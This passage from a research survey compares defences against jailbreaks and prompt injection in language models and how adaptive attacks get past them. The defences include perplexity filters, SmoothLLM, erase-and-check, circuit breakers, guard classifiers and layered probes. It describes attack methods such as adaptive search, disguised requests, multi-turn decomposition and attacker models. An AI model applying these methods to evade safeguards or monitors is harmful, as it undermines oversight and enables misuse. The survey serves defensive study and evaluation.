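The same filter had stopped nearly all attacks from the unadapted versions. Boreiko and colleagues say the earlier low success rates created a false sense of security, and their table supports this. A stricter threshold protects better. When they set it to let through 95% of real text, random search could hardly succeed on more than 25% of requests to Llama 2, but a service using that threshold would reject far more ordinary text.

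The two teams also disagree about whether increasing the computation an attack needs counts as protection. Jain and colleagues argue that it does, because real attackers have limited computing power and GCG already needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier. Boreiko and colleagues think the extra computation can make a weak defence look strong. In a test on 50 requests to Llama 2, their random search succeeded 62% of the time whether the filter used pair counts or Llama 2's own perplexity. The computation needed differed by a factor of about 4.5, which is less than the best speed-up over GCG that projected gradient descent had already achieved.

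An attacker still has to know about a filter and run a new search to get past it. Filters also stop people from reusing published gibberish, which plain searches such as Rando and Vaiter's still produce.

### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

A defender can also paraphrase every prompt before passing it to the chat model. A good paraphrase preserves the request but not the exact tokens of the adversarial suffix. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the paraphrasing.

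Retokenisation is milder because it doesn't change the characters in the prompt. A tokenizer builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, so skipping some merges splits "studying" into "study" and "ing". Jain and colleagues skipped 40% of the merges at random. The model then reads the same text as a different sequence of tokens, which may no longer contain the combination the search found.

The table combines their tests of the two defences. The attack was a GCG suffix optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco.

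| Model | Request alone | With suffix | Suffix, paraphrased | Suffix, retokenised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5–6% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31% | 95–96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca 7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | not reported |
| Falcon 7B | 78% | 70% | not reported | 78% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It made little difference for Alpaca, which complies with most harmful requests even without a suffix. The small drop in attack success on Alpaca came from the paraphraser, which sometimes refused to rewrite a harmful prompt and passed on its refusal instead.

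Retokenisation removed only part of the attack's effect, and it raised the share of plain harmful requests that Vicuna complied with from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suspect that models learn to refuse requests in their usual tokenisation and do so less reliably when the tokens change. They propose using random tokenisation during training as well.

Paraphrasing and retokenisation both reduce the quality of ordinary answers. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, paraphrasing lowered performance by roughly 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Part of the loss occurred because GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing, occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewriting it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Retokenisation lowered Vicuna's win rate from 54% to 48% and Guanaco's from 53% to 49%.

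An attacker can try to get past a paraphraser by searching for a prompt that makes it output the adversarial suffix unchanged. In one example from Jain and colleagues, GCG found a string that made Llama 2, used as the paraphraser, return all ten tokens of a chosen suffix. This search needs the paraphraser's weights, so a service that keeps its paraphraser private is harder to attack this way.

One attack on retokenisation used a suffix of single characters separated by spaces, which leaves no long tokens to split. It succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna with the defence in place, no better than the original suffix. But it succeeded only 7% of the time with no defence, so its failure is weak evidence that retokenisation works.

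### SmoothLLM

Changing a few characters often breaks a GCG suffix. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that altering a tenth of the characters could cut the attack's success rate from 98% on Vicuna, and about 51% on Llama 2, to below 1%. Their defence doesn't know where the suffix is, so it alters the whole prompt:

1. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes q% of the characters in each.
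2. It runs the model on every copy, and a judge decides whether each reply is harmful.
3. It takes the majority verdict and returns one of the replies that agree with it.

Suppose there are 11 copies, and the model refuses each with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that at least six refuse is

Σ C(11, t) × 0.7ᵗ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵗ, summed from t = 6 to t = 11

where C(11, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from 11. The sum is about 0.92, so voting has raised the chance of a refusal from 70% to 92%. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely, however. If the model refuses each copy with probability 0.4, the majority refuses only 25% of the time, and a single altered copy would have been safer.

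The defence therefore depends on how often an altered copy makes the model refuse. To calculate this, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. The prompts they used on Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. With q = 10%, SmoothLLM changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 5, the attack fails on about 99% of copies, and a majority vote stops it almost every time. If k is 17, 16 changes are never enough to break the suffix, so the formula predicts no protection.

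Robey and colleagues call the resulting formula a certificate. In robustness research, a certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed more often than a stated rate. SmoothLLM's certificate covers only suffixes that are as fragile as the assumption requires. Experiments showed that GCG's suffixes were fragile, but nothing prevents an attacker from finding less fragile ones.

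Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, avoid the number k. They prove that a majority of N copies will refuse with probability at least 1 − ε if the chance of refusal on a single copy is at least

1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

The bound applies to any defence that votes over independently altered copies. Although it is described as tight, for 11 copies and ε = 0.08 it requires a refusal rate of 84% per copy, while the exact sum above shows that 70% is enough. It also doesn't establish whether the model will refuse altered copies of a given attack at the required rate, which is a harder question.

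In tests, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%. It also helped against PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a readable prompt until the prompt works on another model. SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Averaged over four models, it reduced PAIR's success rate by 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter.

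SmoothLLM runs the model N times for every prompt. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to find a suffix, while SmoothLLM needs at most 20 to stop it. This comparison makes the defence look more efficient than it is, because an attacker computes a suffix once and may reuse it on many requests, while the service must run the extra queries for every message, including those from honest users. However, even with only two copies of the prompt and 10% of characters swapped, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to 14% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2.

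Damaging the text also makes the model less useful. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) therefore uses rewrites that preserve the meaning, such as summaries and translations, instead of random character changes, and takes a vote over those rewrites. Lin and colleagues combine the two approaches by damaging each copy to break the attack, then repairing it with a rewrite so that the model reads ordinary text.

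Robey and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, which optimised GCG suffixes against a smooth approximation of SmoothLLM because the defence's random edits and vote provide no gradients. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones. But the failure of one optimiser is weak evidence of safety, as it was with ARCA and GBDA in 2023. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences it tested.

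### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proved a guarantee that doesn't depend on the suffix being fragile. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the method rejects the prompt.

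To prove this, let R be a harmful request that the filter flags, and let s be a suffix of ℓ tokens, where ℓ is at most d. The attacker sends R ‖ s. One version the method checks is the prompt without its last ℓ tokens, which is R. The filter flags R, so the method rejects the prompt.

The argument holds whatever s contains, whether gibberish, fluent text or a suffix designed with full knowledge of the defence. The method catches at least as large a share of attacked requests as the filter catches of plain ones, so a developer can measure the guarantee without running any attack. Llama 2, prompted to act as the filter, flagged 92% of AdvBench's harmful requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests in its test set.

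The proof assumes that adding a suffix leaves the request's tokens unchanged. If the first letters of the suffix merge with the last word of the request into a single token, erasing whole tokens may never recover the request.

Covering suffixes of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks, one for the full prompt and one for each length. The number grows quickly if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, because the method then has to try every set of tokens that might be the attacker's. For a prompt that arrives with 50 tokens, up to two of them inserted, it needs

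1 + 50 + (50 × 49)/2 = 1,276 checks

Six inserted tokens would require about 18 million checks, and twenty about 10¹⁴. With DistilBERT, the average measured time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 28 seconds for six.

More checks also mean more chances to reject a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged each version with an independent probability of 0.5%, 21 checks would reject 10% of safe prompts and 1,276 would reject nearly all of them. In practice, the errors overlap because the versions resemble each other. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on fragments of safe prompts to help it recognise them as safe. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the method accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. ChatGPT wrote these safe prompts, so they may be tidier than what real users type.

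Kumar and colleagues tried faster variants of their filter that give up the guarantee. When the DistilBERT classifier saw only the full prompt, GCG could fool it every time with a 20-token suffix. Checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts restored detection to over 90%. That sample would include the request with exactly the suffix removed only about 30% of the time, so the classifier must also recognise many prompts that still contain part of the suffix.

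Any error the filter makes also affects the certified figures. With Llama 2, the proof does not cover the 8% of harmful requests that the filter misses. DistilBERT's perfect score was measured on requests from the dataset that supplied its training examples, AdvBench, which Meade and colleagues had shown to be repetitive. Even for similar requests, 120 successes in a row are compatible with an error rate of about 2.5%.

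The proof also holds only if the attacker leaves the original request intact. If the attacker recasts the request as a scene in a novel, there is no added block of tokens to remove. Deleting the end of the prompt shortens the scene but never leaves the bare request that the filter can recognise. Kumar and colleagues list attacks that change the request itself as a problem for future work.

### Readable jailbreaks against these defences

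Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested how much this limitation matters. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Most of the prompts were fluent and used devices such as role-play or hypothetical scenarios. The attacker knew nothing about the defence, which should have made defending easier.

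The perplexity filter flagged none of the prompts in 3,000 trials. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier likewise missed all the handwritten jailbreaks in 2023. Changing how many tokens erase-and-check deleted did not change the attack success rate, as expected, because the prompts had no suffix to delete.

SmoothLLM's random changes raised the attack success rate. Noise that breaks a fragile suffix can leave a readable request clear while making the model less likely to refuse it. Best-of-N attacks also scramble characters at random, repeating until the model complies. SmoothLLM's earlier success against PAIR shows that this doesn't happen with every readable attack.

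Pratap and colleagues also tested a monitor that adds up evidence of harmful intent over a conversation and ends the conversation when the total passes a threshold. This rule provably detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms, if the evidence tends to rise once the attack begins. But an attacker can divide a harmful goal into questions that each look harmless, so the evidence may not rise. The monitor missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks. Its designers had not specified how to add up the evidence, so Pratap and colleagues chose a method themselves, and another method might do better.

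For any one type of attack, they found that the choice of model affected the success rate more than the choice of defence did.

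## Defences that retrain or guard the model, tested by adaptive attackers

The filters and rewrites described so far don't change the chat model, and readable jailbreaks often get past them. Developers can also retrain the model to resist attacks, or have a second model screen its inputs and outputs. In the original tests of most published defences of this sort, attacks almost never succeeded, but those attacks were usually not designed with the defence in mind.

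### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers run an attack during training and teach the model to resist whatever the attack finds. They look for weights θ that

minimise over θ: E[ max over a of L(θ, x, a) ]

where x is a harmful request, a is the attacker's text, and L is a loss for failing to refuse, such as −log p(refusal | x ‖ a). The inner search looks for the text that the current model handles worst. The outer step changes the weights so that the model handles it better, and then the search starts again on the new model. For image classifiers, *The Attacker Moves Second* notes, only training with such a search inside the loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in it. Training on a fixed list of attacks failed quickly once attackers adapted.

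The inner search takes much more computation for text. A standard GCG run tests 256,000 suffixes, so a full run at each of a thousand training steps would take 256 million evaluations. The training of R2D2, the model meant to resist GCG suffixes, therefore kept a pool of suffixes and ran only a few GCG steps on them between weight updates. This protected R2D2 well against the search used in training, but much less against a handwritten prompt or ADC followed by GCG.

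Latent adversarial training replaces the token search with a search over the model's internal activations:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(θ, h(x) + δ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here h(x) stands for the activations at a chosen layer and δ for a change to them, no larger than ε. Activations are continuous, so a few gradient steps find a damaging δ, as they do for pixels. The training is meant to cover the activations that new text attacks will produce, but it may not, because a prompt can move them further than ε. Some of the changes also match no possible text, so the model may learn to resist attacks that nobody could type. *The Attacker Moves Second* did not test this method.

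### Circuit breakers

Safety training mostly changes the first words of a reply. Circuit breakers target what happens inside the model while it writes a harmful answer, however the answer began. Developers run harmful answers through the original model and the model in training, and compare the activations h_old and h_new. They also do this for ordinary conversations. The two losses are

- on harmful answers: max(0, cos(h_new, h_old))
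- on ordinary text: ‖h_new − h_old‖²

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activation is (3, 4), an activation of (4, −3) brings the first loss to zero. The model then can't continue the harmful answer as the original model would have, and usually breaks off or produces nonsense. The second loss keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to the original model's.

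The measured protection from circuit breakers has depended heavily on the attack. In principle it shouldn't, because the training data consists of harmful answers rather than attack prompts. Geisler and colleagues got past circuit breakers far more often by changing GCG's objective, and *The Attacker Moves Second* later reached a 100% success rate with a reinforcement-learning attack on requests from the same benchmark, HarmBench.

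### Training against injected instructions

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign are defences against prompt injection. Both put the user's instruction and the untrusted data in separate parts of the input, and train the model to follow only the instruction. In StruQ, developers plant commands in the data and fine-tune the model on replies that ignore them. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation, with two replies to each input x. The preferred reply y⁺ carries out the user's instruction, and the rejected reply y⁻ obeys the injected one. The loss is

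−log σ( β log[ p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

where p₀ is the model before this training, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls when y⁺ becomes more likely than it was, or y⁻ less likely.

Such training relies on the model learning a general rule from particular injections, but the model could instead learn to ignore only text that looks like the injections it has seen.

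### Protective prompts and guard classifiers

Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed protective suffix s to every prompt. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, describe how it alternates between improving the attack and improving the suffix:

minimise over s: max over a of −log p(refusal | x ‖ a ‖ s)

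This is the formula for adversarial training with a few tokens in place of billions of weights. It takes far less compute, but a few tokens can change the model's behaviour in far fewer ways. Obidov and colleagues argue that a fixed suffix also can't suit every prompt. They found that fixed protective prompts did poorly on weakly aligned models and on harmless requests that sound harmful. In their method, a small network reads the model's activations at the end of the prompt, generates a protective vector for that prompt, and inserts it into a later part of the computation.

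A guard classifier is a separate model that scores the prompt, the reply or both for harmfulness and blocks anything above a threshold. It requires no change to the chat model. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. The classifier is a neural network too, so an attacker can search for text that fools it and the chat model at once.

### Adaptive evaluation

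Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works, a principle that dates back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's writing on military ciphers in 1883. For a defence D, the quantity of interest is then

worst-case success rate = max over attacks a of ASR(a, D)

Testing any one attack gives only a lower bound on this maximum. Running more old attacks may not raise the bound much, because the defence's designers probably had those attacks in mind.

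In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, tried to raise the bound for twelve published defences. For each one they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. All the attacks repeat the same loop, in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects the best and updates the method for the next round. They came from four families:

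- **Gradients.** This was ordinary GCG, which they used only against RPO. They consider gradient attacks on text still unreliable.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model without safety training proposed an attack, saw the reply and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. It ran 32 such sessions for each test case. Training then changed its weights to favour what had worked in the sessions that scored above average. The attacker model also received the section of the defence's paper that explains its method.
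- **Search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time, after seeing how the target had responded. A second model scored each attempt from 1 to 10, and the algorithm kept a varied pool of good ones. It could send the target up to 800 queries per case.
- **People.** More than 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

An optimiser can also exploit the scoring method. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attack repeated a word many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This scored well but revealed little about the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand.

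### Results for the twelve defences

The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case tested against circuit breakers and StruQ, and 98% of the time against RPO, where GCG reached 96%. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads planted text while doing office tasks, but the search reached 96%. The token searches in *Claudini* also broke Meta-SecAlign, although their goal was only to make it print one word.

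The reinforcement-learning attack also beat Data Sentinel, which checks whether text can distract a model from repeating a secret key. The attack's text passed the check and switched the main model to a different task, which the model did with over 80% accuracy.

The other seven defences protect an agent without retraining it. Spotlighting uses delimiters to mark which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are guard classifiers. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. The table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. "Fixed attack" is a standard template that comes with the benchmark, and the last column counts only the cases where the search succeeded.

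| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

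PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely, so a test with that attack alone would have made both look perfect. PIGuard also blocked so much harmless text that the agent completed only about half as many tasks as before. Spotlighting barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed attack on Gemini. Nasr and colleagues also cite a rate as low as 1% for Spotlighting combined with Meta-SecAlign, but the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time on Meta-SecAlign without Spotlighting. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked even with no defence, so any defence would have scored perfectly. Mia and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure how much a defence adds to the model's own resistance.

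With Llama 3.3 as the agent, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about the defence, and 95% when it had exact details of how the defence worked.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching offer no improvement over an undefended model. But on GPT-5 Mini, their search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 69% with sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. With about 80 test cases, the drop to 47% is too large to come from the choice of cases alone, although single runs of the search vary a lot. They expect that a bigger search budget would raise the rates on this model too.

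### The human contest

The contest had 40 challenges. In each one, contestants wrote text for an agent to read, watched what the agent did, and tried again. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, which rewarded people for shortening attacks that already worked. Contestants didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

Human contestants and the automated search attacked the same 29 combinations of model, defence and task. The contestants collectively succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because a combination counted as broken if any of several hundred people succeeded once, whereas the search had a single run. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

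The share of individual submissions that worked was often tiny. On GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, it was 0.2 to 0.3%, about the same as without the defence. However, these shares are a poor measure of the defences. With PromptGuard, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. A classifier that only blocks text can hardly make an attack easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part in each challenge and how much they had practised.

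### How far the results reach

Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no limit on the attacker's computing power. They argue that a defence which fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors isn't secure in the way a good cipher is. The search, however, was limited to 800 queries. Its progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200, and half of its successes on an undefended Gemini came within 13. Its results are therefore hard to dismiss on the grounds that any defence will look bad against an attacker with unlimited resources.

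A better reason for caution is that the search against a guard classifier received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which a company can hide. A company can also suspend an account that keeps triggering the classifier, and none of these experiments allowed for that.

A defence that eventually fails can still be useful if it slows attacks down. PIGuard raised the median number of queries needed to attack Gemini successfully from 13 to 46, and that figure excludes the 29% of cases where the search never succeeded. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign needed 37 queries, compared with 14 for ordinary Llama 3.3. An automated attacker can easily make thirty extra queries, but each one gives a monitored service another chance to notice the attack. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have some practical value against unsophisticated attackers.

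The attack success rates also don't show which defence is strongest, because each defence faced a different set of attacks and the tests used several benchmarks and models. The rate was 100% against circuit breakers and 71% against PIGuard, but those two tests differed in goal, attack and underlying model, so PIGuard may not be the stronger defence.

The choice of defences also limits the conclusion. Of the twelve, only RPO and circuit breakers were meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten protect against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues also left out systems that plan all of an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted data, because injected text can't change the plan and most of their attacks would have failed automatically. Such systems offer protection that none of the twelve defences had, but only for tasks where the agent doesn't need to read the data to decide what to do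 next.

### Layered classifiers

AI companies still use guard classifiers, but more elaborate ones than the four that failed in 2025. The best published figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes an Anthropic system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers write a "constitution", a list of what is harmful and harmless, and use it to generate the examples that train the classifiers.

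An earlier version had one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Attackers got past it by disguising requests and answers so that neither looked harmful on its own. The newer version therefore uses an exchange classifier, which checks the reply as the model writes it, reading each part together with the prompt. Disguises can also make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Two that Cunningham and colleagues tested cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%.

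An exchange classifier is expensive to run on every conversation, so they put a cheaper one in front of it. It sends anything suspicious to the second classifier instead of blocking it, and can therefore afford many false alarms. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the first costs about 1/3, and about 10% of exchanges go on to the second. The average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

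In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a score from activations that the chat model has already computed:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

where ψₜ holds the activations at token t, and W and b are learned numbers. This costs almost nothing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous figure. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

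Training the probe raises a difficulty, because it has to judge a reply while the model is still writing, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless sentences. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

where z̄ₜ is the average. If three positions have averages of −2, −2 and 3, the third gets nearly 99% of the weight. The probe can then score the harmless opening low without a penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts most of the penalty on any confident false alarm.

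Adding a second layer helps most when the two layers make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of attacks independently, together they miss only 1%. The probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. But those scores came from previously collected attacks. An adaptive attacker looks for inputs that get past both layers, and Nasr and colleagues found that adding more detectors did not stop their attacks.

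To test the whole system, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to find a single technique that would make the model answer eight forbidden questions. They called a technique a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, first version = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
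|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the last system without finding a technique that got it to answer all eight questions. The cost saving is clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain than the paper suggests. If the last system were as vulnerable per attempt as the first, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Skilled testers outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, with much effort and automated tools.

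The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the classifiers running in the background. It includes any harmful requests they correctly flagged, so the share of wrongly refused queries is lower. But the mistakes don't affect all users equally. For example, the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

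Other companies use similar designs. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind runs low-compute probes before larger classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system whose first stage only checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic.

### Safeguards on the models of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that cover much more than weapons. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Because a false alarm gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal, the company can more easily accept a higher number of false alarms.

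Outside testers who were offered rewards found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. In another outside test, Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single-message request about cyberattacks, even when testers used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. That test used fixed attacks, so it provides little evidence about attackers who adapt.

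Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The company trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the developers had already seen that attack. The classifier also flags more harmless programming work.

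The same post describes a "safety margin". Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches only harmless material. The company doesn't expect to prevent every jailbreak, but aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

The margin burdens honest users, particularly in the fields it covers. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 and its successor 5.1 to expect to get the weaker model often in cybersecurity work. In August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), but it kept virology and toxicology blocked.

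In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a further layer of defence by having Claude assess each conversation for misuse after it replies. On Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious, with false alarms on 1% of the rest. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, there would be about a hundred false alarms for every harmful one. The method is therefore better suited to choosing conversations for closer review than to blocking them automatically.

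All these layers screen a model's inputs and outputs, which may not be enough for agents. Mia and colleagues found that a defence can filter out an unsafe final reply after the agent has already made unsafe plans, stored harmful material in its memory or used its tools unsafely.

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Its chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), as reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company also delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections. Amodei may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address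 security* (Johnson, 2026).

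## Token search compared with natural-language jailbreaks

Many closed services withhold the output probabilities that a token search needs, so natural-language attacks are the practical choice against a closed model. But experiments comparing the two directly have produced conflicting results about which is stronger when the attacker can use both.

### Kinds of readable attack

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave two explanations for why natural-language jailbreaks work. First, a model's objectives can conflict. Developers train it both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and a prompt can use the first objective to override the second, for example by giving the model a role to play or setting rules that don't allow a refusal. Second, safety training covers less than base training does. Models learn rare languages and simple ciphers from base training,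 so a model may understand a disguised request without having learned to refuse it.

PAIR and TAP, both from 2023, use an attacker model to write the jailbreak prompts. PAIR repeatedly revises a single prompt, while TAP explores a tree of revisions and prunes the unpromising branches. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, point out that PAIR's target sees only the newest prompt. An earlier refusal therefore can't make the target more cautious, but the attacker also can't lead it gradually toward a harmful answer.

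In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced testers a chat window and 30 minutes per harmful request. Up to three testers tried each request independently. They used fiction, disguised harmful terms, and asked series of questions that each looked harmless. About 92% of their successful attacks took more than one turn.

Hagendorff and colleagues replaced the human tester with a reasoning model, which can plan in a scratchpad that the target never sees. Four such models each held ten-turn conversations with nine targets about 70 harmful requests. The attacking models received instructions at the start and no help afterwards. They used flattery or rapport in 85% of their messages, an educational or research setting in 69%, and a hypothetical one in 66%. Most of these tactics were already in the instructions, so the models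 invented little themselves.

Researchers can also train an attacker model with reinforcement learning. According to *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), attacker models with one billion parameters have jailbroken much larger models this way.

### Cost, control and detection

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that GCG takes 20 minutes on an A100 processor for one request to a seven-billion-parameter model. Chao and colleagues say in their paper's title that PAIR can jailbreak a model "in twenty queries". The reasoning models sent ten messages per conversation. Human testers' successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, but Li and colleagues estimate that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks. Token search needs less computation per request if one suffix works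 on many requests.

Token search gives the attacker more control over the exact wording of the model's output. GCG could usually make Vicuna output a chosen string word for word, whereas a model persuaded by a natural-language jailbreak answers in its own words. Someone who wants instructions for a crime doesn't need exact wording. Prompt injection often requires one precise action, but a plain sentence can name that action, so readable text works there too.

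Perplexity filters catch ordinary GCG suffixes but let readable jailbreaks through. However, a readable prompt has to convey the harmful request in a form the target understands, and a second model may understand it too. Mia and colleagues tried nine attacks, most of them readable, on Llama 3.1 8B. Paraphrasing every prompt cut the attacks' average success rate from 34% to under 1%, but the model then refused 33% of harmless test prompts, up from 8%. Erase-and-check did not protect against PAIR or TAP, which succeeded slightly more often with it than without it.

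Mazeika and colleagues compared how well GCG suffixes made on Llama 2 and Vicuna and TAP prompts made on GPT-4 transfer to other models. The TAP prompts succeeded more often on a mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo (62% against 39%) and on Gemini Pro (31% against 18%), but less often on Claude 1 (1.5% against 12%). These results are only weak evidence that readable text transfers better, because the two attacks had different source models, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from the same developer.

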